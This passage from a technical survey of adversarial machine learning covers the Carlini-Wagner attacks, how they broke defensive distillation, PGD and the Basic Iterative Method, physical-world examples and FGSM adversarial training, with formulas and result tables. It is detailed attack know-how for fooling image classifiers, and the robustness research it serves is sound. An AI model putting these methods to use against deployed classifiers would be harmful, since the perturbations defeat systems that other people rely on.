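A direct attack has more information than a transferred one, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, the model is probably masking its gradients. Goodfellow and Papernot concluded from such comparisons that defensive distillation masks gradients by accident, although Papernot was the first author of the paper that proposed it. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concluded more generally that transferred examples can get past any defence that disrupts the search for adversarial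 examples but leaves the wrong predictions in place.

### Two reports from July 2016

Carlini and Wagner first broke the defence with a slightly modified JSMA in a short 2016 note, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by T before applying softmax, so that the gradients no longer vanished. They also simplified the formula for ranking pixels and chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair.

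On a network distilled at temperature T = 100, the modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The comparison gives no sign that distillation added protection, but it does not show that distillation made the network weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

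Two versions of JSMA had failed on distilled networks, for different reasons. Papernot and colleagues had used the softmax outputs, whose gradients vanish. The original version used the logits, which have usable gradients, but it weighted all logit changes equally. It would reject a pixel that raised the target's logit by 10 if the pixel also raised the logit of a very unlikely class by 15, although the second change does not affect the prediction. Distillation enlarges such irrelevant changes along with all the others.

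In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST test images against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against one distilled at T = 100.

The two reports are consistent because FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, so it leaves a pixel unchanged where the gradient is zero. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) examined the FGSM images from their own distilled networks in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. On MNIST and on notMNIST, a set of images of letters, most were identical to the originals, and the networks classified them correctly. When tested on perturbations made for other models, the distilled networks generally did no better than undefended ones, and often did worse.

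Carlini and Wagner recommended finding out why an attack fails against a new defence. An attack that is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation can fail for superficial reasons, as JSMA did against defensive distillation.

### Building the L2 attack

The modified JSMA worked against one defence under one distance measure. In their longer 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner looked for an attack that would reliably find very small perturbations on any network. They started from the same problem as the L-BFGS attack, again with t as the target class.

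As in that attack, a function with a useful gradient has to replace the requirement that the class be t. Carlini and Wagner used an objective function f that is zero or negative when the network outputs t and positive otherwise, and added it to the distance:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c·f(x + δ) over δ, subject to x + δ in [0, 1]

Here c multiplies the objective rather than the distance, so a larger c gives more weight to reaching the target class. The L-BFGS attack had used the cross-entropy loss for t as its objective. Carlini and Wagner's main innovation was to compare seven objectives systematically. They ran each on 1,000 attack problems, and the results for MNIST with randomly chosen targets were as follows:

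| Objective | Average L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss for the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| Highest other probability minus the target's, with a minimum of zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| A smoothed version of that difference | 3.47 | 44% |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability, with a minimum of zero | 4.03 | 55% |
| Another function of the logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
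| Highest other logit minus the target's, with a minimum of zero | 3.47 | 100% |
| A smoothed version of that difference | 3.53 | 100% |

The averages cover only successful attacks, which makes the objectives that failed on harder cases look better. The distances can be compared only with one another, because those for the logit difference in Carlini and Wagner's main MNIST results are about half as large.

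They chose the logit difference, often called the logit margin. For the cat photograph with "dog" as its target, the margin is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. If a perturbation changes the logits to 3.0, 3.2 and 1.0, the margin is 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2, and the attack has succeeded. The final form of the objective is

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i for the altered image x′. The constant κ, called the confidence, sets how far the target's logit should rise above all the others. With κ = 0, the objective stops falling once the target draws level with its closest rival. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until the target leads by 5. Carlini and Wagner normally used κ = 0, which gives the smallest perturbations. Other researchers later used the same loss in fixed-budget attacks, including Projected Gradient Descent.

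### Why cross-entropy did badly

In Carlini and Wagner's results, attacks using cross-entropy succeeded every time, with perturbations about 25% larger than those from the logit margin. Three of the probability-based objectives failed on roughly half of the images, yet Carlini and Wagner describe cross-entropy as the worst of the seven objectives.

According to Carlini and Wagner, the constant c has to suit the whole path from the original image to the adversarial one. The target's logit rises almost in a straight line along this path, but its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then climbs steeply. They measured an average slope of about one millionth near the original image and one half near the adversarial example. c therefore has to be about a million to make any first step worthwhile. Once the slope increases, such a large c makes the distance term negligible, and the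 optimiser moves quickly towards the target class without keeping the perturbation small. The logit margin has a nearly constant slope, so one moderate value of c works throughout.

This explanation works well for the objectives based on probabilities but is less convincing for cross-entropy. The derivative of the target's cross-entropy loss with respect to its logit is pₜ − 1, which is close to −1 at the start. With only two classes, cross-entropy differs from the smoothed logit margin by at most a constant, and the smoothed margin did well in the same experiment. How the software computed the loss may have contributed to the poor result.

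### From the objective to a valid image

Every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to ensure this. The attacker can clip the image after every step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Clipping inside the objective function avoids that problem, but if a pixel's value has gone far above 1, small changes to it have no effect, so its gradient is zero and the optimiser cannot bring it back.

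Carlini and Wagner settled on a change of variables. For each pixel, the optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number wᵢ, and the attack computes the pixel's value as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. A pixel of 0.95 corresponds to a w of about 1.47, and doubling w to 2.94 raises the pixel only to about 0.997. For the logit margin, this method gave an average distance of 3.47, compared with 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective.

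The full L2 attack is then

minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c·f(½(tanh(w) + 1)) over w

Carlini and Wagner solved this with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts each variable's step size using a running record of its gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer. To avoid getting stuck in a poor solution, the attack can also start from several random points near the original image and keep the best result.

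The attack has to find c separately for each image. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, while values above 1 always did but made the perturbation larger than necessary. The attack therefore uses a binary search, trying a smaller c after each success and a larger one after each failure. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best available in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

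The last step rounds each brightness value to one of 256 levels so that the result can be stored as an image. Rounding mattered little for earlier attacks, since it hardly affects a perturbation of 0.1 per pixel. Carlini-Wagner perturbations were small enough that rounding undid some of them. When this happened, the attack changed one pixel at a time, by one level, until the image fooled the classifier again, and this search never failed.

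### The L0 and L∞ attacks

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack works by elimination. It first runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient of the objective at that pixel. It permanently resets the pixel that contributed least to its original value and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. When the L2 attack no longer succeeds, the L0 attack returns the last successful image. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds more.

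L∞ distance causes a different problem because it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the penalty applies only to the first change, so the next step may reduce the first to 0.49 and raise the second to 0.50. The optimiser can go back and forth without making progress.

Carlini and Wagner replaced the L∞ distance with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ:

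minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σ max(δᵢ − τ, 0)

All the large changes now shrink together. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and tries again from that solution. It stops when it can no longer find such a solution.

### Results on plain and distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner ran all three attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used the same architectures as Papernot and colleagues, and distilled their networks at T = 100. Every attack succeeded on every image, for both plain and distilled networks. With randomly chosen target classes, the average distances were:

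| Attack and dataset | Plain network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 16 pixels | 19 pixels |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels | 15 pixels |
| L2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no protection. This fits the MNIST results but understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where distillation increased the L2 and L∞ distances to the adversarial examples by about 80%. Even so, the resulting L∞ change of 0.023 is only about six brightness levels out of 255, less than the later standard budget of eight.

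Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As in the original experiments, JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose. But the average distance between the original images and the adversarial examples found by the L2 attack did not depend on the temperature (correlation −0.05).

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) later supported this conclusion with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class and no gradients, so large logits cannot disrupt it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it found perturbations of similar size for distilled and undistilled networks.

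The new attacks also improved on earlier ones against undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack, aimed at whichever wrong class was easiest to reach, with DeepFool, an untargeted attack. Their attack changed images by an average L2 distance of 1.36 on MNIST, against 2.11 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against 0.85.

For L∞ distance they compared their attack with FGSM and with a version of FGSM that takes many small steps. They let both sign methods search for the smallest ε that worked on each image. With random target classes, the success rates and average distances on plain networks were:

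| Dataset | FGSM | FGSM in small steps | Carlini-Wagner L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42%, 0.26 | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51%, 0.029 | 100%, 0.014 | 100%, 0.013 |
| ImageNet | 2%, 0.064 | 99%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.006 |

FGSM failed on 98% of the ImageNet attempts even though it could use any ε. It moves the image along a single direction, and the target class may not lie along it. Repeating the step with a fresh gradient each time mostly solved this problem and did almost as well as the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

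The L2 and L∞ attacks were more precise than earlier attacks but typically 10 to 100 times slower, and about 10 times slower than FGSM applied repeatedly in small steps. When comparing objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of c and 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 gradient computations for one image, where FGSM needs one. They noted that 1,000 steps were usually enough. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for an attacker with one image to alter but far too slow for making new adversarial examples throughout training.

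### High-confidence examples and the transfer test

The L2 attack relies on the gradients of the logits, which a future defence might also hide. Carlini and Wagner therefore proposed a second test, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on an undefended network and tries them on the defended one.

Examples made with κ = 0 are poorly suited to this test because they lie just across the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary is in a slightly different place. A larger κ produces examples further inside the target class, which are more likely to be on the wrong side of both boundaries.

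To measure this, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When they distilled the second network at T = 100, the share still reached 100%, but only at κ = 40.

Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defence run a strong attack on it directly and also show that high-confidence examples do not transfer to it. In 2017 they applied their attack to ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

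*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) described a revised defence that avoided the original's numerical problems. Direct and transferred attacks caused similar error rates on the revised networks, which suggests that these networks did not mask their gradients as the original ones had.

### Whether a simpler attack would have been enough

Katzir and Elovici argued in 2019 that the Carlini-Wagner attack broke defensive distillation because it was targeted, rather than because of its sophistication, which researchers often credit. They trained a network to tell two MNIST digits apart and distilled it at T = 30. Untargeted FGSM mostly failed, but targeted FGSM, which is just as simple, succeeded. This happened even though the two versions have the same goal when there are only two classes, since the only wrong answer is the target.

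The formula for the gradient explains the difference. In the cat example with logits of 400, 250 and 100, the probabilities are 1, 0 and 0. An untargeted attack uses the loss for "cat", whose rates of change with respect to the three logits are 0, 0 and 0. An attack aimed at "dog" uses the loss for "dog", whose rates are 1 − 0, 0 − 1 and 0 − 0, or 1, −1 and 0. This gradient is as large as it can be because the network gives "cat" a probability of 1 and "dog" a probability of 0.

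In 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez tested networks distilled at T = 50 on MNIST and notMNIST. They found that the gradients for untargeted FGSM vanished but those for targeted FGSM did not, and that the distilled networks were about as vulnerable to the targeted attack as other networks.

These results seem to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's report that L-BFGS, also a targeted attack, failed because its gradients rounded to zero. The most likely reason is a difference in software. If a program first computes the probability of "dog", it gets zero, and because the logarithm of zero is not finite, it has no usable gradient. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids this problem and gives a loss of 400 − 250 = 150 with a usable gradient. JSMA, another targeted attack, failed because it depended on changes in the softmax outputs, as Katzir and Elovici acknowledge.

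Carlini and Wagner reported that distillation still resisted FGSM after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. If rounding were the only obstacle, this correction should also have made FGSM work.

Katzir and Elovici are probably right that breaking the defence did not require a sophisticated attack. Carlini and Wagner reported in a July 2016 note that a few changes to JSMA were enough. Their more elaborate attack was still useful because it finds very small perturbations. A simple attack can show that a distilled network has adversarial examples, but this one can also show whether they are any further from the original inputs than on a plain network.

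Katzir and Elovici's broader conclusion is much harder to accept. They argue that a targeted attack uses the same gradient that trains the network, so a defence could block such attacks only by making the network unable to learn. Training and targeted attacks do both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. But this gradient gives an attacker only a direction in which to change the image. The attack must also reach the target class within the perturbation budget, and a network could have usable gradients while its nearest adversarial examples lie outside that budget.

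## Projected Gradient Descent, 2016 to 2017

FGSM needs only one gradient per image but often misses adversarial examples within its budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack rarely misses them but can need 200,000 gradients. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), a compromise between the two, takes many small FGSM steps, computing a new gradient before each one and moving the image back within the budget whenever it leaves. Biggio and colleagues used much the same method to get PDF files past a detector in 2013, but the version in general use was developed from FGSM.

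### The Basic Iterative Method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called their repeated form of FGSM the Basic Iterative Method. It starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and applies the rule

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₙ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues measured brightness from 0 to 255 and set α to 1, the smallest change an image file can store. They ran the attack for ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller. For ε = 16 this gives 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to change by the full 16.

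Many ImageNet classes are nearly alike, so an untargeted attack may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version that aims for the class with the lowest predicted probability.

They ran all three methods on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a leading network of the time. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget, ε = 2, but raising ε to 32 made little further difference. Accuracy approached zero only near ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. The Basic Iterative Method lowered accuracy more than FGSM when ε was below 48, and the least-likely-class version caused errors on most images even at small ε.

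### Printed and photographed examples

Earlier attacks on neural networks had assumed that the attacker could feed exact pixel values to the classifier. To find out whether adversarial examples survive a camera, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, by hand and in ordinary indoor light. Software cropped each picture from the photograph, and Inception v3 classified it. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each method and budget. At ε = 16 the results were:

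| Method | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on photos of them | Accuracy on photos of clean images | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic Iterative Method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly after they were printed and photographed. An adversarial image counts as successful if the network misclassified it but classified the clean original correctly.

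The attack that worked best on image files worked least well once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtler perturbations that iterative methods find, which depend on exact pixel values that a printer and camera do not preserve. A second test, using only images on which the attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence, supports this explanation. That selection should have favoured the attacker, and accuracy on the FGSM photos did fall to 5.1%, but on the Basic Iterative photos it was 60.0%, higher than for randomly chosen images.

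The photographs were all taken from roughly straight ahead. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that the experiment did not cover rotation, skew or zoom. When *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with budgets from 2 to 16, printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations. Attacks succeeded when they computed the loss from the network's predictions on the printed and photographed image, in many cases reducing accuracy to zero. These attacks did poorly on the original files, so an attacker has to optimise for the form of the image that the classifier will receive.

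### The PGD algorithm

Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point to the iterative method in 2017 and ran it repeatedly from different starts. They described the method as projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss, which is why the name says "descent" although the attack raises the loss. To attack an image x of class y with budget ε and step size α:

1. Choose a random perturbation δ within the budget, and clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
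2. Compute the input gradient at the current point, g = ∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y).
3. Take a step of size α. For L∞, replace δ with δ + α·sign(g). For L2, replace it with δ + α·g/‖g‖₂.
4. Project δ onto the budget. For L∞, lower any entry above ε to ε and raise any entry below −ε to −ε. For L2, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its length exceeds ε.
5. Clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 for a fixed number of steps.
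7. Return to line 1 with a new random δ, as many times as the computing budget allows. The attack succeeds if any of these runs produces a wrong class.

The gradient in line 2 has to be computed at the current point. Mądry and colleagues' printed formula computes it at the original image, which must be a slip, because every step would then go in the same direction and the attack would end at the same point as FGSM.

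Both steps in line 3 follow from the argument behind FGSM, applied over a distance of α instead of ε. The sign step gives the largest predicted rise in the loss when the limit applies to each pixel separately, and a step along the gradient gives the largest predicted rise when the limit applies to the step's straight-line length.

Taking the sign of the gradient or dividing the gradient by its length also makes the step size α easier to choose, because the step no longer shrinks when the gradient is small. A gradient of exactly zero still gives no direction.

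Projection means moving to the nearest permitted point. With a budget of 0.25, the L∞ projection turns a perturbation of (0.3, 0.4) into (0.25, 0.25), which changes its direction. The L2 projection halves its length from 0.5, giving (0.15, 0.2) in the same direction. The original image is valid, so the clipping in line 5 only moves pixels closer to their original values and cannot push the perturbation back over the budget.

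The number of steps has to suit the step size. A pixel that starts at one edge of an L∞ budget of ε may need to move 2ε to reach the other. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, so a pixel could move by at most 0.4 of a possible 0.6. On CIFAR-10, their seven-step attack used steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, so a pixel could move by at most 14 of a possible 16 intensity levels. Their longer attacks, with 100 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, were long enough to cross the full range.

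A few steps of PGD are enough against an undefended network. FGSM left a CIFAR-10 network with 32.7% accuracy, while seven steps of PGD left it with 4.1% and twenty steps with 3.5%. Restarts matter more on networks that resist attack. On an MNIST network trained with PGD, one run of 40 steps left 93.2% accuracy and one run of 100 steps left 91.8%. Twenty runs of 40 steps left 90.4%, and twenty runs of 100 steps left 89.3%.

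### A worked example

Take an image with two pixels and suppose that its loss, measured relative to the unaltered image, is

L = δ₁ + δ₂ − 20δ₁²

with an L∞ budget of 0.1. The gradient is (1 − 40δ₁, 1), which is (1, 1) at the start. FGSM therefore raises both pixels by 0.1, where the loss is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0. The attack has used its whole budget and gained nothing, because raising the first pixel helps only briefly.

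PGD with steps of 0.025, started from zero to keep the arithmetic simple, does better:

| Step | Gradient before the step | δ after the step | δ after projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.025, 0.025) | (0.025, 0.025) | 0.0375 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0.025, 0.05) | (0.025, 0.05) | 0.0625 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0.025, 0.075) | (0.025, 0.075) | 0.0875 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (0.025, 0.1) | (0.025, 0.1) | 0.1125 |
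| 5 | (0, 1) | (0.025, 0.125) | (0.025, 0.1) | 0.1125 |

After the first step, the first pixel's gradient is zero, so the pixel stops changing. The second pixel continues to the edge of the budget. The fifth step takes it to 0.125, and the projection returns it to 0.1. The loss cannot go higher within the budget, because δ₁ − 20δ₁² peaks at δ₁ = 0.025 and the second pixel is at its limit.

The step size of 0.025 happens to land on the peak. With steps of 0.03, the first pixel overshoots the peak and alternates between 0.03 and 0. Once the second pixel has reached its limit, the loss switches between 0.112 and 0.1, so the result depends on when the attack stops. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the best point from the run or by shrinking the steps, which later attacks do automatically.

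### Overlapping names

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner had used the term "projected gradient descent" to mean clipping each pixel to the range from 0 to 1 after every step. This clipping does not project the perturbation onto a budget ε.

In Mądry and colleagues' tables, "CW" refers to PGD with a fixed budget and the Carlini-Wagner loss (the gap between logits) in place of cross-entropy, not to the original Carlini-Wagner attack. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy against 30 steps of this attack, compared with 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy.

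"Basic Iterative Method" and "PGD" often refer to the same attack. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017), for instance, treats them as two names for one method. But PGD's random start is a real difference, because an attack that always begins at the original image gives the same result every time and so gains nothing from restarts.

### One hundred thousand restarts

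The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers the loss. PGD may stop at one of them while a much higher one exists elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues tried to measure how serious this problem is.

Madry et al. (2017) took five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each until the loss stopped rising. They did this for ordinarily trained networks and for networks trained with PGD. For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. The losses were much lower on the PGD-trained networks, but just as concentrated.

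The runs ended at different points, typically about as far apart as two random points within the perturbation budget. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, that is an L2 distance of about 6.9, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The perturbations were also nearly at right angles to one another. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. PGD had therefore found many separate maxima of nearly equal height.

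Some of the successful perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM could not have found them.

The narrow range shows that PGD gives consistent results on these images. It is weaker evidence that the results are close to the best possible, because the same algorithm produced all 100,000 of them. If random starts almost never led to a high, narrow peak, that peak would not appear in the data. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that such isolated maxima might exist, but argued that they would be hard to find with gradient-based attacks.

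### The first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these experiments that no first-order attack (one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input) would find significantly better maxima than PGD does. PGD would then be a "universal" first-order adversary, and a network that resists it would resist every first-order attack. This gave them a reason to train networks on PGD examples, which approximately solves the min-max problem of minimising the largest loss an attacker can cause.

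Mądry and colleagues limited the attacker to first-order methods, on the grounds that nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses them. They compared this restriction with modern cryptography, where a cipher has to withstand only attackers whose computing time is at most polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The analogy is imperfect because a polynomial-time attacker may use any algorithm that is fast enough, whereas a first-order attacker may use only gradient information. A real white-box attacker has all the network's weights and no reason to use only gradients.

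Some later evidence supported the conjecture. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that for a two-layer network with a quadratic loss, projected gradient ascent very probably reaches a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps. The conjecture requires this maximum to be close to the highest one, which the proof does not establish.

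In a 2017 paper, Carlini and colleagues tested how close a gradient attack, Carlini-Wagner rather than PGD, came to finding the nearest adversarial examples. They calculated the true minimum distances for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons using Reluplex, a program that can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. Reluplex finished in 38 of 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's average L∞ distance was 0.042, and the true minimum averaged 0.038. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for the conjecture.

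In many cases in the same data, the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack had found. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and reached a worse solution, and starting from random nearby points helped little. A small initial step towards the true minimum corrected this, but an attacker would not know which way to step.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured what PGD itself misses. They translated the network and the budget into a set of linear equations with some yes-or-no variables, which a solver can settle exactly. The table gives the share of MNIST test images that each method got misclassified, for small convolutional networks that had each been trained to resist the budget shown:

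| ε | PGD | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD missed an adversarial example for almost one test image in ten. The misses were concentrated among images whose nearest adversarial example lay just inside the budget, where few starting points lead to it. Tjeng and colleagues noted that a network could look robust under PGD simply because most of its adversarial examples lie just inside the budget. Their solver is not a first-order attack, so its results do not show that another gradient method would have done better than PGD.

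In *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) challenged the conjecture directly. Their interval attack calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output over a small region around the current image. The bounds are parallel linear functions, and their shared slope describes the whole region rather than a single point. For example, if the output for an input x between 0 and 1 lies between 2x and 2x + 3, the slope is 2. The attack follows this slope for a few steps to find a promising starting point, then runs ordinary PGD from there.

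Wang and colleagues repeated the 100,000-restart experiment on two images. PGD from random starts never caused an error, and its final losses clustered between 0 and 1, much as Mądry and colleagues had observed. The interval attack caused an error in more than 50,000 of its 100,000 runs. The experiment shows that PGD's final losses can cluster tightly even when there are much higher maxima that it would reach from a better start. It does not show how common such cases are, because Wang and colleagues had picked images on which PGD failed and their attack succeeded.

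Their success rates on 1,024 MNIST test images give a better idea of the frequency. All three networks had been trained with PGD at ε = 0.3:

| Network | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Interval attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Five hidden layers | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% |
| Convolutional, released by Mądry and colleagues | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% |

All the attacks ran for the same amount of time on the first two networks, which allowed PGD to take thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues describe their method as first-order, which is debatable because calculating the bounds requires the network's weights as well as gradients of the loss.

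Other attacks also beat PGD. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, found that an attack without gradient descent gave robust accuracy similar to or significantly lower than that given by PGD and Carlini-Wagner. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) provided a closer test of the conjecture. Its modified gradient method clearly outperformed PGD on adversarially trained networks, even though PGD ran to convergence.

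The conjecture held up best on the kind of network that inspired it. Mądry and colleagues published an MNIST network as a public challenge and, according to the *mnist challenge* page, opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks in November 2017. A copy on Ecosyste.ms shows that the interval attack left 88.42% accuracy in February 2019 and that the best entry, from August 2021, left 88.00%. Mądry and colleagues' own strongest PGD attack had left 89.3% on a network of the same design, so four years of further attacks lowered accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

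The conjecture is probably false as a universal statement, but the evidence fits a weaker claim that PGD with many restarts comes close to the best known attack on some networks. An evaluator cannot tell from PGD's results alone whether a particular network is one of them.

### PGD and Carlini-Wagner compared

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack both follow gradients over many steps, and they differ mainly in what they try to find out:

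| | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there an adversarial example within ε? | How far away is the nearest adversarial example? |
| Result for each image | Success or failure at one budget | A distance |
| Gradients per image in the original papers | 7 to 2,000 | Up to 200,000 |
| Main settings | ε, step size, steps, restarts, loss | Distance measure, search for c, steps, confidence κ |

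PGD is the natural choice for testing a claim about a stated budget, and it needs little enough computation to be practical inside a training loop. Carlini-Wagner is better suited to comparing two networks when no budget is fixed in advance. The difference matters if robustness changes abruptly with ε. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at a budget of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just above that value, which a single PGD test at 0.3 would not reveal.

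An evaluator can also use a fixed-budget attack to measure distances, by searching for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) did this with the Basic Iterative Method, using 20 steps of 0.15ε at each budget. Scaling the step size with ε lets the attack reach the edge of the ε-ball at every budget.

Neither attack consistently finds better adversarial examples than the other. Carlini and Wagner reported that their L∞ attack needed smaller changes than the iterative sign method in most comparisons. But on CIFAR-10, when each attack could target the easiest wrong class, the sign method needed an average change of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for theirs. Each attack did better on one of Wang and colleagues' two fully connected networks.

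With poor settings, both attacks make a model look more robust than it is. Forty PGD steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.04, however large the budget. A Carlini-Wagner attack returns distances that are too large if it stops too early, tries too few values of c or uses a high κ.

Evaluators can also choose the wrong distance measure. The Carlini-Wagner attack's average L2 distance on an undefended MNIST network was 1.76. A distance of that size could come from changing every pixel by 0.06 or just four pixels by 0.88. Only the first would fit an L∞ budget of 0.3, so evaluators cannot judge an L∞ claim from an L2 result unless they also check the largest pixel change in each image.

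More steps and restarts do not help PGD if the gradients are useless. On a defensively distilled network whose cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, untargeted PGD stays at its random starting point, so twenty restarts only test twenty random points. Using the logit gap as the loss solves this, so the choice of loss can matter more than the number of steps.

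## Adversarial training since 2014

In each round of adversarial training, an attack generates adversarial examples against the current network, and the network is trained on them. The network therefore learns to resist only what that attack finds. In the method's early years, researchers mostly used one-step attacks for both training and testing, so the tests could not reveal what the training had missed.

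### Training on FGSM examples

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images in 2013, but the method became practical only with the speed of FGSM. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on an equal mixture of two losses:

½·L(θ, x, y) + ½·L(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

Half of the training loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and the other half is the loss on an FGSM version of that image. The training program recomputes the FGSM version as the model's parameters change.

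For logistic regression, FGSM finds the perturbation of size ε that raises the loss most, so training on FGSM images minimises the worst-case loss exactly. The loss on the attacked image is ln(1 + e^(ε Σ|wᵢ| − ys)). In the earlier example with 784 pixels, ε Σ|wᵢ| was 1.57, so an image with ys = 1 has a loss of 1.02 and one with ys = 6 has a loss of 0.01. The penalty on large weights almost disappears once the classifier is confident enough that ys is well above ε Σ|wᵢ|. Ordinary weight decay adds a penalty on the weights directly to the loss, so that penalty remains however confident the classifier is.

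On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM training cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% for the original network without adversarial training to an average of 0.78% for a larger network trained with it. Training on random noise left the error rate on FGSM examples at 86% to 90%, so the gain in robustness came from using the gradient to choose the perturbation.

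### Label leaking

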